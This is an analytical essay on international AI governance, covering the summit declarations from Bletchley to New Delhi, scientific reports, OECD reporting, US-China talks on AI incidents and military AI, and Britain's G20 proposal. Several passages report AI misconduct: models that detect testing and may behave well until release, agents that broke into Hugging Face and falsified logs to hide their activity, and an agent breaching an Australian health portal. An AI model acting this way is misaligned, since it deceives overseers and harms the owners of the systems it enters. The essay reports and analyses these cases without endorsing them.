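Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea of pacing in September, but none of them pledged that his company would accept a specific limit if the others did. Anthropic has come closest to such a pledge, with the promises to delay in its revised policy. Tech Trenches also describes a June 2026 pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as one the company would never have to keep because some rival would always refuse. A pledge that needed only the two or three leading developers to agree would be easier to trigger, though it would leave each of them more exposed to competition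 from the companies behind them.

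## Governments' declarations on AI and the science behind them

The last step of Amodei's plan for pacing AI is an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments. When he published the plan, governments of both kinds had been signing joint declarations on AI for almost three years. They expressed concern in these declarations more often than they promised action. They never finished the most specific task they set themselves, agreeing on when a model becomes too dangerous.

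### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is a statement of concern, which a government could not later break. They also promised to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. A government could keep that promise largely by participating in meetings.

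The summit still led governments to commission a scientific report on advanced AI. Probably no one else would have commissioned one with the backing of both the United States and China. The declaration deserves less credit for the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at about the same time, since Britain had set up a task force on frontier AI months earlier.

In Seoul on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. The day before, 16 companies had promised to set their own thresholds. The ministers planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their examples of severe risks included a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade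 human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

Even this was only a promise to write proposals. But a shared threshold could have helped governments and developers coordinate, as a known threshold did in the chip game. The ministers would have had to choose theirs without knowing where the danger began, but the 30% club had set its target under similar uncertainty.

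Governments did not go on to agree on thresholds. Neither the Paris statement nor the declaration they endorsed in New Delhi a year later contained any. They came closest in November 2024, when government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU published shared principles for assessing a model's risks, including that others should be able to reproduce the assessment. The institutes agreed in general terms on how to measure risk, but not on what level of risk is unacceptable.

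Legislators have since set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Developers above these thresholds must follow the rules but can continue training.

Scientific uncertainty cannot fully explain why the ministers' promise lapsed. Companies had much the same evidence, and most of those that signed at Seoul still wrote thresholds, though inconsistent ones. But a company can set its own thresholds, while 27 governments had to agree on theirs. The United States also had a new administration by the time the governments met in Paris.

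### Paris and New Delhi

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris statement in February 2025, which dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and public trust. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security.

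Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, describe a general turn from safety towards innovation and competition, which extended well beyond Paris. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At their summit that June, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity and hardly discussed how to govern the leading models.

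In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, China and Britain again all endorsed a common declaration. India announced 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects on computing resources, skills and research.

| Text | United States | China | Main concern about frontier AI | Main promise |
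|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm is possible | Joint research and more meetings |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Help with weapons, evading oversight | Proposals for shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | Declined | Signed | Trust and safety in general terms | Cooperation on access, jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Security and trust in general terms | Voluntary projects on access and skills |

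Neither of the texts that both powers accepted requires them to limit anything. Downs and colleagues would predict this. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to a declaration's worth. The Seoul ministers' statement had fewer signatures than New Delhi's, and China did not sign it, but it contained the only promise in the table that could have led to a common limit.

### Two scientific bodies

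At Bletchley, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries and by bodies such as the UN and the EU. The experts summarise evidence but do not recommend policies. The US government declined to back the second edition.

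In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. They are to report annually to a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

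Supporters often compare such bodies with the panels that advise governments on climate change. Unlike the ozone panels, whose findings could lead directly to tighter limits on CFCs, the AI panels report to governments that have not accepted any limits that could be adjusted.

### What the experts agree on

In the 2026 report, experts agree that AI already does harm, for example through fraud, fake intimate images and help with cyberattacks. They also agree that models are improving quickly but unevenly, and that no single safeguard is reliable, so developers should use several layers.

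Experts disagree most about how bad the harm could become. Some think it implausible that people could lose control of AI, others think it likely, and still others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Their disagreement is wider than in the chip game, where every possible loss was serious. A government that follows the most sceptical experts may see no reason to give up anything.

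The experts could not say at what point AI systems become dangerous either. They judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision. Nobody knows which combination of skills would be enough. The evidence on biological weapons is also inconclusive. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. Experts remain unsure how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and working with them in a laboratory, still protect the public.

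The report gives no agreed figure for the cost of safety. It describes how competition pushes developers to spend less time on testing, and it notes that economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs and growth. The cost of a year's delay depends on those effects, because most of it would be benefits that arrive late.

The experts agree more closely about the limits of tests. A model's results before release do not reliably predict what it will do afterwards, and some models can detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous model might behave well until its release. Better tests would help with every other disagreement, because governments cannot enforce a threshold without a way to measure it.

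The report calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that do little good, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may happen first. DuPont's promise to act on proof carried the same risk of acting too late.

Some new evidence has emerged since February. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to hide what they were doing. They therefore evaded oversight outside a laboratory, one of the behaviours the Seoul ministers had said could pose a severe risk, though this does not show that people will permanently lose control of AI.

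On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to members of Parliament from a letter that Britain's AI Security Institute had sent him. According to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*, the institute is "highly uncertain" but believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

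More research will narrow these disagreements but may not settle what governments should do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that would end once a council of experts judged AI safe enough. A government that trusted the science might still reject the council's verdict because it worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or was willing to accept a higher risk. As an alternative, Finke proposes asking the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a listed set of safety problems. These questions are easier to answer, but governments would learn less about the overall danger from a correct answer.

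### Reports under the G7 code

In its Hiroshima code of 2023, the G7 asked developers to take eleven kinds of action, including testing their models, publishing the models' abilities and limits, and protecting them from theft. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a scheme through which developers can report what they are doing. Participants fill in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they assess risk, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

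Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, in spring 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC. Twenty is a small number, since any developer of advanced AI can take part. Developers with good practices to describe also had the most reason to file.

The reports let readers compare how companies organise their safety work. The OECD's analysis found that large technology companies tended to use more elaborate methods, such as red-teaming, and that few others had adopted tools for marking AI-generated content. Customers and smaller developers can copy good practices from the reports. The reports are much less useful for judging whether a particular model is safe, because companies describe their general procedures and do not have to publish test results.

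The G7 scheme is a pledge-and-review system with very little review. The G7 wrote the pledge and each company describes how it carries it out, but the OECD does not verify or grade the answers. In laboratory experiments, review looked most promising when players graded each other after everyone had contributed. The nearest equivalent here would be for outsiders to check a company's answers from one year against its conduct in the next. The answers are public and follow a common format, which makes this easier, but nobody is responsible for doing it.

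### A channel between Washington and Beijing

China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so the United States has had to deal with it separately. American and Chinese delegations met in New York on 20 September 2026. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held this first dialogue as part of their regular trade talks. Combining AI with trade gives each side something to offer in return for cooperation, but it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips.

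Six days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. They did not promise to slow down or limit any system. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

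The channel is meant to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. This is a coordination problem, since neither government gains from a conflict started by mistake. A voluntary arrangement is therefore more likely to work here than a voluntary limit on training.

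A message is useful only if the sender would be less likely to send it after a real attack than after an accident. Suppose American officials discover an intrusion from China and think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Beijing would send a warning after 80% of accidents and a false one after 30% of attacks. The officials should then put the chance of an accident at 73% if they receive a warning and 22% if they don't.

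A government that says nothing therefore looks guilty, even if it doesn't know what happened. This is a realistic danger, because some of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 never noticed. The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

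They had not publicly defined an incident when they announced the channel. Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might count, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Including small incidents would produce many warnings and might expose weaknesses that each side would rather hide, but a higher threshold would exclude the incidents from which researchers could learn the most.

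*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, raised similar questions. It called for China and the United States to agree on what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report an incident, and what happens if it fails to. It argued that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. An incident channel could therefore reduce uncertainty about the danger as well as prevent misunderstandings.

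### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

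The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but not limits on military systems. It is therefore doubtful that China has made any public promise.

It is also unclear what would break the promise. Neither government has explained whether it would be enough for a commander to approve a whole operation and let software choose each target. They have not described any monitoring either, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Like the 2015 promise on hacking, this one covers activity inside a rival's own systems, which outsiders can hardly see.

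Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in November 2024 that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Neither government plausibly wanted to give that decision to a machine, so the understanding required little restraint. The new understanding covers more operations and could require more restraint, because armed forces see speed as an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military had sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents.

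The formal dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had set it for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the dialogue took place. The only known outcome from November is therefore an unwritten understanding about military AI. The two sides have agreed to build an incident channel but have not yet built it.

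### The American case against international oversight

The Trump administration objects first to giving an international body authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Trump repeated this objection in Shenzhen, opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

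He also thinks cooperation would waste an American advantage. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that China wanted to stop American progress. Bessent argues that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using.

These objections have some merit. An international inspector could leak a company's secrets to its rivals, and a rule that many countries had to approve would be slow to change in a field that changes every month. If a limit were easy to evade, the most careful countries would bear most of the burden. Delays would also postpone benefits, for example in medicine.

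The case for oversight starts from harm that crosses borders. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, but Australia has no authority over how OpenAI tests its models in California. American rules could have protected Australia, but they would not restrain a Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments each have less reason to restrain their own companies if they expect the other's to carry on. In September 2026, twenty states and the European Union called for global coordination on AI.

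The evidence is mixed on how the American lead over China affects cooperation. Finke puts the lead at about seven months, well below Trump's estimate. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But a country that leads also has more room to be careful. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a race, the country that was behind refused to pause. Chan also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks.

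Countries can also agree to international limits without giving up control permanently. Finke studied treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set specific criteria for ending its restrictions. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed-term cap on the computing power used to train a model. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and Finke suggests four months' notice so that the remaining members could respond before an outsider caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took roughly that long.

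This would answer part of the objection about sovereignty, but Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The American government judges the danger differently, and a president who thinks AI is almost completely good has little reason to accept even a temporary cap. That judgement may be changing. Trump said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he did not say which ones or who would enforce them.

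### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to find a form of agreement that the United States and China would both accept. Both countries belong to the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency Britain takes over for 2027. Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards. He now wants G20 leaders to approve a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

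IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out the four safeguards that he proposes:

- People must stay in control of AI systems and be able to notice problems and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts must be able to assess how well companies manage the risks.
- The public must benefit, for instance through science and medicine.

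Reporting incidents and admitting independent experts are the most promising parts, because others could check whether a country requires them. They would also supply some of the evidence that scientists lack. The commitment to "human control" needs to be defined much more precisely before anyone could break it. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and these might provide some of that detail.

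Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into practice at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The precedent is encouraging about procedure, but governments had stronger reasons to act in 2008. The harm had already happened, most large economies had suffered from it, and they had financial regulators who could apply new rules. With AI, governments still disagree about how bad the harm will be, and many have no regulator for frontier models. When Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, Britain itself had promised a law on the most powerful models but had not passed one. They judged Britain's international leverage to be limited because it lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's market power and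 China's economic weight.

G20 governments have easily agreed on how to talk about AI. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, in which governments never described AI as a race or a rivalry. This is better evidence of diplomatic habit than of Turobov's conclusion that cooperation can survive tension elsewhere. During those same years, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, and both countries invested heavily in getting ahead.

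American resistance is the largest obstacle. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises Politico's reporting, reports that Britain is likely to avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks. One person familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", in which countries that want an agreement go ahead without waiting for the rest.

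Such a coalition could share incident reports and set common tests even if the United States and China stayed out. But most developers of the most capable models are in those two countries, so the coalition could limit those models only if its members were prepared to restrict access to their markets. The Montreal Protocol's members threatened countries outside it with similar restrictions. Burnham has not proposed such restrictions. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before acting.
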